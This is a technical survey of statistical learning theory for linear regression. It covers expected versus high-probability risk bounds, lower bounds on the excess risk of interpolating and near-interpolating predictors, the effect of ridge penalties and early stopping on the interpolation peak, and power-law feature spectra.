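Many theorems about least squares have the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most B(δ)". If B(δ) is the smallest such bound, its average over δ between 0 and 1 is the expected risk. With Gaussian features and p = n, B(δ) is about σ²n/δ² for small δ, so the average is infinite. When p and n differ by g, B(δ) grows like δ^{−2/(g+1)} as δ shrinks, so the average is finite once g is at least 2.

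A theorem can bound the expected risk in this way only if it holds for every failure probability δ, however small. Mourtada notes that the usual high-probability bounds do not, because the probability with which they hold cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. Even if a bound fails with probability as small as e^{−n}, the samples on which it fails can make the expected risk infinite.

An expectation always gives a high-probability bound, but the bound is often loose. By Markov's inequality, the risk exceeds 100 times its mean with probability at most 1%. For n = 100 and p = 50, this gives a bound of 102σ². Chebyshev's inequality, which also uses the standard deviation, gives 1.44σ².

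Far from the threshold, the typical risk and the expected risk are nearly equal, so one can fairly compare a high-probability bound with the exact expectation. Near the threshold, a correct high-probability bound can be far below the expected risk. At n = p = 100, for example, a bound of 10,000σ² holds for roughly nine training samples in ten, while the expected risk is infinite.

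## The lowest excess risk open to predictors that fit the noise

An exact fit must reproduce the noise in the training responses, which puts a lower limit on its excess risk. For isotropic features, Zhu and Lu used this limit to show that every exact fit has the heavy tail near the threshold. The limit's average has a simple lower bound for almost any features, and a weaker limit applies when the fit is only approximate.

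### The price of an exact fit

Let Z = XΣ^{−1/2} be the matrix of whitened features, and let u = Σ^{1/2}(b − β) be the error of a coefficient vector b. The excess risk of b is then |u|². As in Zhu and Lu's argument, an exact fit must satisfy Zu = ε, so no interpolator has an excess risk below

ε'(ZZ')⁻¹ε.

Muthukumar and colleagues call this value the fundamental price of interpolation, and they call the predictor that attains it the ideal interpolator. The value depends on the noise and the features but not on β.

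The ideal interpolator depends on β, so nobody can compute it from data alone. In the earlier example with the single sample x = (3, 4) and β = (2, 1), the ideal interpolator is (2, 1) + ε(3, 4)/25, and its excess risk is ε²/25. The minimum-norm fit has the same error from noise, plus a bias of 1.

A good estimate of β is enough to get close to the ideal. Suppose the features are isotropic and b₁ is any estimate of β. Adding the minimum-norm fit to its residuals gives b₁ + X⁺(y − Xb₁), which fits the data exactly and has excess risk

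|Π(b₁ − β)|² + ε'(XX')⁻¹ε.

This is at most the excess risk of b₁ plus the excess risk added by fitting the noise. Muthukumar and colleagues use such a two-step fit when β has few nonzero coefficients. They recover the signal with a sparse method, then spread the remaining noise over all the features. They prove that the resulting risk has the best possible order among interpolators.

An exact fit that uses few features cannot spread the noise in this way. *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting* (2021) gives an example with p = n² in which the minimum-norm fit has an excess risk of order 1/n at most. The risk of basis pursuit, the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, shrinks no faster than 1/log² n. Some popular interpolators therefore have an excess risk far above the lowest that an exact fit can achieve.

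### A lower bound for any full-rank features

For p at least n, Holzmüller proves that the minimum-norm estimator satisfies

E[excess risk] ≥ σ²n/(p + 1 − n)

whenever X has full rank with probability one and the noise variance is at least σ². The proof bounds the average price, so the result holds for every other interpolator too, as Ghosh and Belkin (2022), in *A Universal Trade-off Between the Model Size, Test Loss, and Training Loss*, point out.

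Averaged over the noise, the lowest excess risk of a predictor that fits the noise is σ² times the sum of 1/Dᵢ², where Dᵢ is the length of the part of the i-th whitened sample orthogonal to the other n − 1. Bounding the mean of this sum from below requires only the mean of Dᵢ². The orthogonal part lies in a space of p − n + 1 dimensions. Each whitened sample is independent of the others and has a mean squared length of 1 in every direction, so Dᵢ² has mean p − n + 1. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of 1/Dᵢ² is at least 1/(p − n + 1), and summing over the n samples gives a lower bound of σ²n/(p − n + 1) on the excess risk.

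Below the threshold, the remainders belong to the columns of Z instead of the rows, and the columns need not be independent. In this case Holzmüller uses Mourtada's leverage argument, which gives the corresponding bound σ²p/(n + 1 − p) for p ≤ n.

With n = 100, the two bounds imply that keeping the expected excess risk from noise below 0.1σ² requires at most 9 parameters or at least 1,100, whatever the features. This applies to OLS and the minimum-norm estimator, without a penalty or early stopping.

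Muthukumar and colleagues had earlier bounded the price with high probability instead of on average. For Gaussian features, the singular values of Z lie between √p − 2√n and √p + 2√n with probability at least 1 − e^{−n/2}, and |ε|² is close to σ²n. The price is therefore at least

(1 − δ)σ²n/(√p + 2√n)²

except with probability e^{−n/2} + e^{−nδ²/8}. For p above 4n, replacing the plus sign by a minus sign and 1 − δ by 1 + δ gives an upper bound. As printed, both corollaries add a further σ², which does not follow from their proofs and would contradict the paper's main conclusion that the price tends to zero when p grows faster than n.

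The next table compares the lower bounds with exact expectations for n = 100 and σ² = 1. The column for Muthukumar and colleagues leaves out the factor 1 − δ, so it slightly overstates their bound. The sphere column uses Holzmüller's exact formula, σ²n(p − 2)/(p(p − n − 1)), for features spread uniformly over a sphere.

| Parameters p | Muthukumar and colleagues | Holzmüller | Sphere, exact | Gaussian, exact |
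|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 100 | infinite | infinite |
| 110 | 0.11 | 9.09 | 10.91 | 11.11 |
| 200 | 0.086 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.1110 | 0.1110 | 0.1112 |

Holzmüller's bound is within 2% of the Gaussian value from p = 200 onwards. At p = n the bound is 100, while the values for the sphere and the Gaussian are both infinite. Holzmüller conjectures that the sphere is the best case. If this is true, the expected risk at p = n is infinite for all full-rank features with at least two samples.

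The earlier bound has the right order, n/p, when p is large, but it is far too low near the peak. At p = n = 100 it gives 0.11, while the excess risk from fitting the noise is typically several hundred. For light-tailed features that are not Gaussian, Muthukumar and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, with a constant that depends on the tails. Holzmüller notes that this constant tends to zero as the tails get heavier. The distribution-free bound shows that heavy-tailed features do not avoid this excess risk.

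### Which feature maps the bound covers

The noise variance may change with x, as long as it is at least σ² everywhere. The features must have finite mean squares and an invertible Σ. The hardest condition to meet is full rank, which for p at least n holds exactly when a random feature vector has probability zero of falling in any fixed linear subspace of dimension n − 1.

The features can still be strongly dependent. For example, the powers 1, x, x², …, x^{p−1} of one continuous input satisfy the condition, although x determines all of them. More generally, suppose the inputs have a probability density and the feature map is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. The condition then holds if at least one set of p inputs has linearly independent feature vectors. This is because the determinant of the p × p feature matrix is an analytic function of the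 inputs, and such a function is either zero everywhere or nonzero with probability one.

Holzmüller uses this to cover polynomial kernels, random Fourier features and deep networks with random weights and activations such as the sigmoid, tanh or GELU. For the random Fourier features and the networks, the inputs do not need a density, as long as no single input value has positive probability. In experiments with p = 30, random three-layer networks all had more noise-induced error than the sphere, while random Fourier features with widely spread frequencies nearly matched it.

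The widely used ReLU activation, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, fails the condition. With positive probability, all the weights and inputs are positive, which makes the network a linear function of its d inputs. The p × p feature matrix is then singular if d < p.

Histogram regression also fails this condition, and its risk can be far below the bound. Suppose p equally likely bins divide the input space, and each feature is the indicator of one bin. The minimum-norm estimator predicts the average response in each occupied bin and zero in the empty ones. At n = p = 30, its expected error from noise is 0.49σ², compared with a bound of 30σ². However, this estimator does not interpolate, because several samples often share a bin. Its average training error is 0.36σ² even with as many parameters as samples.

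### Predictors that stop short of an exact fit

Ghosh and Belkin extend the floor to near-interpolators. If an algorithm always returns a linear predictor with training error at most τσ², where τ is below 1, then

E[excess risk] ≥ σ²(n/p)(1 − √τ)².

The assumptions are essentially Holzmüller's. The theorem applies to any algorithm, including one that is given β, and to each individual problem, whereas Mourtada's minimax theorem concerns the worst case over β.

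The form of the bound is easiest to see with one sample. Suppose its whitened feature vector z has length √p and the noise is either σ or −σ. A predictor with training error τσ² leaves a residual of size σ√τ, so its prediction at the sample is at least σ(1 − √τ) away from the true value. The shortest error vector u that produces a gap of this size lies along z and has squared length σ²(1 − √τ)²/p, which is the bound for n = 1.

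The proof starts from the same reduction as for exact fits. With n samples, the training error of b is |Zu − ε|²/n and its excess risk is |u|². The problem is therefore to find the shortest u that fits the noise ε to within τσ², and it no longer involves the signal. If the true relation is not linear, the part that no linear predictor can express acts as additional noise, and the bound still holds.

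The next step replaces the limit on the training error with a charge η ≥ 0 for exceeding it:

|u|² + η(|Zu − ε|²/n − τσ²).

If u satisfies the limit, the bracket is at most zero, so the expression is at most |u|². The expression's minimum over all u is therefore a lower bound on the excess risk. This argument is called weak Lagrangian duality. The minimising u is the ridge regression of ε on Z with penalty 1/η.

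Let h₁, …, hₙ be the eigenvalues of ZZ'/p and set μ = n/(pη). Writing "mean" for the average over the n eigenvalues, and averaging over noise of variance σ², the ridge estimate has

- training error σ²·mean[μ²/(h + μ)²],
- squared length σ²(n/p)·mean[h/(h + μ)²].

Choose μ so that this training error equals τσ². The bracket then averages to zero, and the squared length is a lower bound on the excess risk. It remains to show that

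mean[h/(h + μ)²] ≥ (1 − √τ)²/mean[h].

Ghosh and Belkin prove an equivalent inequality by differentiating with respect to μ, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is quicker. It gives

√(mean[h/(h + μ)²]·mean[h]) ≥ mean[h/(h + μ)] and √τ ≥ mean[μ/(h + μ)].

The two right-hand sides sum to 1, so the left-hand sides sum to at least 1, and rearranging gives the inequality. A whitened sample has an average squared length of p, so mean[h] has expectation 1. Jensen's inequality then gives the theorem.

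The theorem requires the limit on training error to hold for every training sample. With Gaussian noise and p below n, no algorithm can guarantee this, because even the best fit occasionally has very large residuals. But the proof uses only the training error averaged over the noise for each X, so the bound also holds for predictors that meet the limit on average. This averaged version of the bound does not need full rank either. The histogram estimator has τ = 0.36 on average, which gives a bound of 0.16σ², below its excess risk of 0.49σ².

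### The exact minimum in the proportional limit

For exact fits, the general bound is σ²n/p, which is weaker than Holzmüller's. At n = 100 and p = 200 it is 0.5σ², about half of both Holzmüller's bound and the exact Gaussian value. To find out how far the general bound falls below the lowest possible excess risk for near-interpolators, Ghosh and Belkin compute that risk in the proportional limit. They assume that the eigenvalues of ZZ'/p follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, that the true relation is linear and that the noise has slightly more than four finite moments. Under these assumptions, the ridge estimate in the proof attains the minimum, so the duality argument is tight.

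They give the minimum as the solution of two equations. Combining these leads to a simpler form. If R is the lowest possible excess risk, then

R = (n/p)·(√(σ² + R) − √(τσ²))².

Since σ² + R is the expected squared error on new data, the lowest excess risk is n/p times the squared difference between the square roots of the test and training errors. The general bound has σ in place of √(σ² + R), so it is accurate far past the threshold, where R is small compared with σ², and poor near the peak, where R is large.

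Setting τ = 0 gives the familiar σ²/(γ − 1). At p = n the solution is

R = σ²(1 − τ)²/(4τ).

The table shows R for σ² = 1, with the general bound in brackets.

| Parameters | τ = 0 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = n | infinite (1) | 24.5 (0.81) | 2.03 (0.47) | 0.125 (0.086) |
| p = 1.1n | 10 (0.91) | 5.14 (0.74) | 1.34 (0.43) | 0.109 (0.078) |
| p = 2n | 1 (0.5) | 0.75 (0.41) | 0.36 (0.23) | 0.051 (0.043) |
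| p = 10n | 0.111 (0.1) | 0.089 (0.081) | 0.050 (0.047) | 0.0088 (0.0086) |

At the interpolation threshold, allowing a training error of 1% of the noise variance lowers the minimum excess risk from infinity to 24.5, and allowing 10% lowers it to about 2. At ten times the threshold, allowing 1% lowers it only from 0.111 to 0.089.

The difference comes from the small eigenvalues. At p = n, nearly all the excess risk comes from fitting noise in a few directions along which the sample hardly varies. Not fitting the noise in those directions removes most of the excess risk and adds little to the training error. The k-th smallest squared singular value of a Gaussian X is roughly π²k²/(4n), so ignoring the worst k directions completely gives τ = k/n and an excess risk of about 4n/(π²k), or 0.41/τ, in units of σ². The best predictor has a somewhat lower excess risk, about 0.25/τ. Far past the threshold,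 the eigenvalues are nearly equal, so no directions are especially harmful to fit.

For the same reason, one cannot simply multiply the risk of the best interpolator by some positive function of τ to get a lower bound near the threshold. Ghosh and Belkin show that for any fixed positive τ, the ratio of the near-interpolator's minimum to the interpolator's goes to zero as p/n approaches 1. A bound of this kind does work further out if the function also depends on γ. For γ above 1 and τ at most 1 − 1/γ, they prove

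R ≥ (σ²/(γ − 1))·(1 − √(τγ/(γ − 1)))².

At p = 2n this gives 0.74 for τ = 0.01, close to the exact value of 0.75, but 0.31 for τ = 0.1, where the exact value is 0.36.

### How many parameters a given accuracy needs

Ghosh and Belkin conclude that a linear predictor with near-optimal risk must be either "classical", with training error close to the noise level, or "modern", with many more parameters than an exact fit requires. They add that near-interpolators need essentially as much over-parameterisation as interpolators.

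Solving the equation for p puts numbers on this. For an excess risk of 0.01σ², the smallest possible models are as follows.

| Training error τ | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 101n |
| 0.01 | 82n |
| 0.1 | 47n |
| 0.5 | 8.9n |
| 0.75 | 1.9n |

For the same excess risk, a predictor with a training error of 1% of the noise variance needs only about a fifth fewer parameters than an interpolating one, but a predictor with a training error of half the noise variance needs over 90% fewer. If the ratio τ of training error to noise variance is fixed below 1, p/n still has to grow in proportion to σ²/R as the excess risk R shrinks, and τ affects only the constant. The claim that near-interpolating and interpolating predictors need the same over-parameterisation is therefore right about the rate but misleading about the number of parameters.

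An excess risk of order n^{−a} requires p of order n^{1+a} unless τ tends to 1, while an exact fit requires only p = n. The classical route is also less strict than "close to the noise level" suggests. With p = 2n, τ must be at least 0.75 for an excess risk of 0.01σ² and at least 0.97 for 0.0001σ².

Ghosh and Belkin argue that the behaviour far past the threshold matters more in practice than the peak, because people usually train large models to a training error well below the test error but not to zero. The table supports their view of the peak, which nearly disappears when the training error is modest.

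### Harm that the bounds leave out

All of these bounds include only the excess risk caused by noise. In the earlier example with n = 100, p = 200, r² = 4 and σ² = 1, Holzmüller's bound is 0.99, but the minimum-norm estimator's expected excess risk is 3.01. The gap is almost entirely bias, which would remain without noise.

An extreme example is a kernel that treats any two different inputs as unrelated. It corresponds to infinitely many features, so the bounds are zero. Its interpolator predicts zero everywhere except at the training points, so noise does not affect its predictions at new points, but it also learns nothing. Holzmüller uses this kernel to show that no distribution-free bound above zero can hold for kernels with infinitely many features.

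When τ is 1 or more, the only possible general lower bound on excess risk is zero, because the true β has an average training error of σ² and no excess risk. A training error of σ² does not guarantee good prediction, however, since a heavily biased model can have the same training error.

The minimum falls as τ rises, but stopping early does not always help a real method. The minimum at each τ is attained by a predictor constructed using the true β, whereas a real method has to learn the signal as it fits the data. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) analyses gradient descent with kernels when some labels follow a linear rule and the rest are unrelated to the input. At one critical choice of kernel, training to an exact fit gives the lowest test error across all the kernels considered and all stopping times, even with extensive label noise. Fitting the noise still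 increases the error there, but stopping earlier would add more error from unlearned signal than it would remove from fitted noise.

The theorems, like the formulas for the proportional limit, do not cover networks that learn their features. Ghosh and Belkin list nonlinear models and classification as open problems.

Good interpolators may also be rare even when the minimum excess risk is low. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) study linear classifiers that label every training point correctly, with many more dimensions than samples and a fixed signal-to-noise ratio. All but an exponentially small fraction of these classifiers have nearly the same test error, and over a large range of settings gradient descent finds one with lower test error. Their theorem does not cover regression, where the exact fits form an unbounded flat space and so cannot be sampled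 uniformly.

A similar calculation is still possible for regression. The excess risk of an exact fit equals the minimum over all exact fits plus the squared distance between its error vector u and that of the ideal interpolator. Exact fits within h of the minimum therefore form a ball of radius √h in p − n dimensions, with volume proportional to h^{(p−n)/2}. In the example with n = 100 and p = 200, the excess risk of the minimum-norm estimator is on average 2 above the minimum. Among all exact fits at most 4 above the minimum, only a fraction 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, are at most 2 above it.

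## What a ridge penalty or early stopping does to the peak

The peak at p = n comes from dividing by tiny eigenvalues of the sample covariance Σ̂. Ridge regression, with its penalty λ on the squared length of the coefficients, limits how far any such division can amplify the noise. Its solution is

β̂_λ = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹X'y/n.

For isotropic features, each eigenvalue u of Σ̂ contributes

(r²/p)·λ²/(u + λ)² + (σ²/n)·u/(u + λ)²

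to the excess risk. The first term is bias and the second is variance. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give this formula for a β of random direction. With Gaussian features, its average over X is the expected risk for every β, by the same rotation argument as for the minimum-norm fit.

The factor u/(u + λ)² in the variance term never exceeds 1/(4λ), while the unpenalised factor 1/u has no upper limit. The expected risk is therefore finite at every n and p, and the heavy tail that Zhu and Lu found near the threshold disappears.

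### The height of the peak under a small penalty

In the proportional limit at γ = 1, the density of the eigenvalues near zero is about 1/(π√u), so the average of 1/u diverges. The penalty suppresses the eigenvalues below about λ, and the rest contribute an amount of order 1/√λ. The exact limits at γ = 1 are

- variance = (σ²/2)·((λ + 2)/√(λ² + 4λ) − 1),
- bias = r²·√(λ/(λ + 4)).

For small λ the variance is about σ²/(2√λ). With r² = σ² = 1, the two terms are as follows.

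| Penalty λ | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.52 | 4.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.171 | 0.618 |
| 10 | 0.845 | 0.007 | 0.852 |

A ridge penalty of 0.0001 lowers the peak from infinity to about 50σ² and adds almost no bias. When the penalty is small, the peak's height scales roughly as the penalty to the power −1/2, so a hundredfold increase in the penalty lowers the peak about tenfold. *Triple descent in quantum linear regression* (2026) finds the same exponent for features that come from measurements of quantum states.

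A small penalty changes the risk curve only close to the threshold. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue is about (1 − γ)²/4 when γ is near 1, so it falls below λ only if γ is within about 2√λ of 1. For λ = 0.0001, that is within 2% of the threshold. These limits also require λ to be well above 1/n², the typical size of the smallest eigenvalue at p = n. A penalty far below 1/n² leaves the fit almost unchanged for most samples.

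### The best penalty

The best penalty for isotropic features is λ* = σ²γ/r². To see why, rewrite the contribution of an eigenvalue u as

(σ²/n)·[1/(u + λ*) + u(λ − λ*)²/(λ*(u + λ)²(u + λ*))].

The second term in the brackets is never negative and is zero at λ = λ*, so the same penalty is best for every eigenvalue. The minimum risk is σ²/n times the sum of 1/(u + λ*) over all p eigenvalues u. With r² = σ² = 1 and p = n, the best penalty is 1 and the risk is 0.618, as in the table. In this case, a penalty that is too large is safer than one that is too small. The risk is 0.852 at λ = 10, still below the null risk of 1, but 1.30 at λ = 0.1.

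The hidden penalty κ from the formulas for correlated features gives the risk at other values of γ. An explicit penalty λ increases it, and κ now solves

n = Tr(Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹) + nλ/κ.

The earlier formulas for bias and variance still apply with this κ. For isotropic features the equation is quadratic, with the solution

κ = ½·(λ + γ − 1 + √((λ + γ − 1)² + 4λ)).

At the best penalty, the expected squared error on new data, including irreducible noise, is σ²κ/λ. The next table uses r² = 4 and σ² = 1.

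| γ | Excess risk, no penalty | Best λ | Excess risk, best λ | Training error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 0.225 | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.25 | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| 1.1 | 10.36 | 0.275 | 1.71 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.5 | 2.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 3.71 | 2.5 | 3.69 | 0.21 |

The peak is gone, but the risk still rises with γ because each row again spreads the same signal over more features. At γ = 10, the best penalty improves on the exact fit by less than 1%.

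The training error of ridge regression is (λ/κ)² times its squared error on new data. At the best penalty, the training error is σ²λ/κ and the error on new data is σ²κ/λ, so their product is σ⁴. For example, at p = n with r² = σ² = 1, the training error is 0.618 and the error on new data is 1.618. The best ridge fit is always a near-interpolator, and its training error falls further below the noise level as the prediction problem gets harder.

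### More data and larger models

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that with the best penalty, more data never raises the expected risk for isotropic Gaussian features. The result holds for every β and every finite n and p. In terms of the singular values sₖ of X, the expected excess risk at the best penalty is

σ²·E[sum of 1/(sₖ² + pσ²/r²)].

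The constant pσ²/r² does not depend on n. A new sample adds a row to X, which cannot lower any singular value, so no term in the sum can grow. They also prove that the risk falls with more data for any larger fixed constant, so the penalty need not be exactly right.

Their theorem on model size covers regression on p random projections of D isotropic features, with the data source held fixed. With the best penalty for each p, the expected risk never rises as p grows. In the earlier noiseless example with n = 40, D = 100 and randomly chosen features, the risk without a penalty was 1.79 at p = 22, infinite at p = 40 and 1.44 at p = 60. With the best penalty, the limiting formulas give 0.93, 0.87 and 0.80. At p = 100 the best penalty is zero, because no signal is left out to act as noise, so both risks are 0.60.

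Even with a tuned penalty, more data can increase the excess risk for some distributions. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a counterexample with two features, only one of which is nonzero in any sample. With probability 0.98 the sample is x = (1, 0) and y = 1. Otherwise x = (0, 1) and y is 20 or −20 at random. With the best penalty for each sample size, the excess risk rises from about 0.157 with one sample to 0.179 with two. This happens because two samples can contain both features, and the same penalty then applies to both coefficients, although the first needs almost no shrinkage and the second needs a lot.

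For correlated Gaussian features with constant noise, they conjecture that the tuned risk still never rises with more data. In a simulation with 15 features of variance 10 and 15 of variance 1, the unpenalised risk peaked at about n = 15 and n = 30, while the tuned risk had no peak. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) has since given results that imply this monotonicity in the proportional limit.

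Nakkiran and colleagues also trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, an image classification dataset. They varied the strength of weight decay, the neural-network counterpart of a ridge penalty. When they used the best strength for each width, test error fell almost steadily as width increased. No single strength was best for all widths, so removing the peak in practice means tuning each model separately.

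### Early stopping

Gradient descent from zero reaches the minimum-norm fit only if it runs to convergence. Ali and colleagues study stopping it earlier, in the limit of very small steps. Each step moves b along X'(y − Xb)/n, and time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. By time t, gradient descent has recovered a share 1 − e^{−tu} of the least squares coefficient in a direction where Σ̂ has eigenvalue u, while ridge regression recovers a share u/(u + λ).

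With λ = 1/t the two shares are similar. Both are close to tu when tu is small, and close to 1 when it is large. The comparison rests on two inequalities for x = tu:

- e^{−x} ≤ 1/(1 + x), which bounds the bias,
- 1 − e^{−x} ≤ 1.2985·x/(1 + x), which bounds the variance.

At every stopping time t, the risk of gradient descent is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. For isotropic features, this holds for every β and every X. For correlated features, Ali and colleagues prove this bound for the excess risk only on average over the direction of β. If both methods use their best settings, the ratio of these average risks is between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with n = 500, p = 1,000 and r² = σ² = 1, the ratio was at most 1.22 at any stopping time and 1.004 at the best settings.

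Early stopping therefore flattens the peak as ridge regression does. At γ = 1, the variance at a large time t is about 0.66σ²√t, compared with 0.5σ²√t for the matching ridge penalty. At t = 10,000, the two variances are about 66σ² and 50σ². The largest eigenvalue of Σ̂ is about 4 at γ = 1, and Ali and colleagues require a step size below its inverse, so reaching t = 10,000 takes more than 40,000 steps. Because the peak develops so slowly, it may never appear in a training run of ordinary length.

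### When the best penalty is zero or negative

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, found real data where exact fits seem to be optimal, which suggests that tuning doesn't always call for a positive penalty. They predicted ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, cross-validation clearly favoured a positive penalty. With all the genes, the smallest penalty tried was the best for five of the ten measurements and close to the best for four others.

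They reproduced this with 64 simulated samples in which all features are weakly correlated and have equal coefficients, and the signal variance is ten times the noise variance. With more than about 600 features, the best ridge penalty λ is negative, which expands the coefficients instead of shrinking them. The ridge formula still works as long as −λ is smaller than the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ̂.

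The result comes from a hidden penalty created by the low-variance directions. At p = 1,000, one direction has variance 101 and carries the whole signal, while the other 999 have variance 1. Those 999 produce a penalty of κ ≈ 14.8, so the minimum-norm fit keeps about 87% of the signal. The best explicit penalty in the simulation was −150 in Kobak and colleagues' units, or about −2.3 here. It lowers κ to 12.3, which raises the share kept to 89%. By the limiting formulas, the excess risk falls only from 0.26σ² to 0.24σ². The minimum-norm fit is therefore already close to the best ridge fit, and the negative penalty is hardly worth using.

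Kobak and colleagues also prove that many weak, irrelevant features act as a ridge penalty. With q added random features, each with variance nλ/q, the minimum-norm predictions converge to those of ridge regression with penalty λ as q grows. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) shows that, in its model, the best explicit penalty is the usual optimum minus the penalty that the irrelevant features already supply, so it can be zero or negative.

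This does not contradict the theorems behind λ* = σ²γ/r², which assume isotropic features or a β of random direction. In the simulation, β points exactly along the direction of highest variance. Such alignment is unrealistic, but Kobak and colleagues argue that real signals often lie mostly in high-variance directions. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (2020) proves that a negative penalty can give lower risk than no penalty for a similar covariance with a few large eigenvalues. A negative penalty does not always help, however. *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) describes a case where feature variances decay like 1/i and the hidden penalty can be too small to be worth cancelling.

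### When the best fit goes below the noise level

Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, ask how closely a predictor must fit the training data to predict as well as possible. They take γ above 1 and a random β with an average squared length of 1. For isotropic features and small σ², the training error of the best ridge fit is about

σ⁴/(σ² + 1 − 1/γ).

The denominator is approximately the squared error on new data, so this follows from the rule that the two errors multiply to σ⁴. As the noise variance σ² goes to zero, the best training error shrinks much faster. Any linear estimator with a training error above a certain multiple of σ⁴ is suboptimal, and its additional risk grows at least in proportion to its training error. If β and the noise are Gaussian, the result holds for essentially all estimators.

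For example, let γ = 2 and σ² = 0.01.

| Fit | Training error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm | 0 | 0.5100 |
| Best ridge penalty | 0.0002 | 0.5096 |
| Ridge with training error σ² | 0.01 | 0.521 |

The best fit has a training error of 2% of the noise variance, but stopping when the training error equals the noise variance raises the excess risk by only about 2%. Most of the risk is bias that remains because, say, 100 samples cannot determine 200 coefficients. Cheng and colleagues show that reaching the lowest risk requires a training error below the noise level, though in this example the risk can be nearly optimal without it. An exact fit is also slightly worse than the best ridge fit, so their result supports near-interpolation more than interpolation.

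For correlated features, their bounds depend on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. They note that the bounds become vacuous in settings such as kernel regression, where this ratio is unbounded.

### Feature variances that follow a power law

In *Near-Interpolators*, Wang, Sonthalia and Hu (2024) study such a setting. The i-th of p Gaussian features has variance i^{−α} with α > 1, and the length of β stays bounded as n and p grow. They choose the ridge penalty so that the training error tends to τσ² for a fixed τ between 0 and 1. The ridge penalty must then shrink like n^{−α}, and the total penalty is κ = kn^{−α} for some constant k.

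The share of the signal that the fit keeps in direction i is i^{−α}/(i^{−α} + κ), or 1/(1 + k(i/n)^α). Summing the shares and their squares over all features and dividing by n gives, in the limit, the integrals

- I(k) = ∫₀^γ dx/(1 + kx^α),
- J(k) = ∫₀^γ dx/(1 + kx^α)².

Wang and colleagues define γ as n/p, so their upper limit of integration is 1/γ. The signal that the fit misses contributes at most κ|β|²/4, which vanishes as n grows, so only noise matters in the limit:

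- squared error on new data → σ²/(1 − J),
- training error → σ²(1 − I)²/(1 − J).

Lowering k moves the fit towards interpolation, which it reaches at I = 1.

When p is much larger than n, integration by parts gives J = (1 − 1/α)·I, so J is half of I for α = 2. A training error of 0.2σ² then requires (1 − I)² = 0.2(1 − I/2), which gives I ≈ 0.63 and an error on new data of about 1.46σ², compared with 2σ² for full interpolation. The table gives the squared error on new data, including irreducible noise, for σ² = 1.

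| Training error | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.80 |
| 0.05 | 1.37 | 1.71 | 2.32 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

For any given training error, the test error is larger when the variances decay faster (larger α), because the fit then has fewer directions of comparable variance over which to spread the noise. At full interpolation, the test error is ασ². The final claim in the paper's theorem, that the test error decreases in α, is a mistake. The paper does not prove it, and it contradicts both the theorem's formula and the abstract.

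These errors do not shrink as n grows, even with unlimited features, whereas the lowest possible excess risk at a given training error tends to zero as p/n grows. Having many parameters does not bring the error to zero if most of the features have negligible variance. The error is larger with fewer features, and full interpolation at p = 2n and α = 2 gives 2.90σ².

With power-law features and a fixed β, the best strategy is almost the reverse of the one in the isotropic case. As k grows, the training error and the error on new data both approach σ², so fitting noise brings no benefit. A large sample is enough to recover nearly all of the signal that matters for prediction, and fitting more closely mostly adds noise. With isotropic features and p above n, much of the signal cannot be recovered, and the best fit has a training error far below the noise level.

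### Why the coefficients grow so fast

Wang and colleagues also prove that the expected squared length of these near-interpolators grows at least like n^α. To push the training error a fixed fraction below σ², the fit must absorb noise in a number of directions proportional to n. Most of these directions have variance of order n^{−α}, and absorbing the noise in one of them requires a squared coefficient of order σ²n^{α−1}. Summing about n such squared coefficients gives a squared length of order σ²n^α. A ridge fit is the shortest vector that achieves its training error, so any other predictor that fits as closely is at least as long.

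When α = 2, p is much larger than n and the training error is 0.2σ², the squared length of the coefficient vector is about 0.074σ²n² plus a bounded term from the signal. The first term is about 740σ² at n = 100 and 74,000σ² at n = 1,000. The error on new data stays near 1.46σ² because the large coefficients belong to features that hardly vary.

This is a problem for norm-based generalisation bounds, which limit the test error of every predictor whose coefficient vector has length at most B. For exact fits, the best bound of this kind that Wang and colleagues cite is of order B²·Tr(Σ)/n, and they assume that a version for near-interpolators would look the same. Tr(Σ) stays bounded when α > 1, so the bound grows like n^{α−1}. In the example with σ² = 1, the expression is about 12 at n = 100 and 120 at n = 1,000, while the true error does not change. Such a bound does not depend on how the long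 coefficient vector lines up with the feature variances. Wang and colleagues conclude that useful bounds must depend on the data, but they do not rule out other bounds that hold uniformly over a class of predictors.

The norm can still be informative when the features are isotropic. *The φ Curve* (2025) analyses the risk as a function of the estimator's norm instead of the number of parameters. Below the threshold, the limiting excess risk equals the estimator's squared norm minus r².

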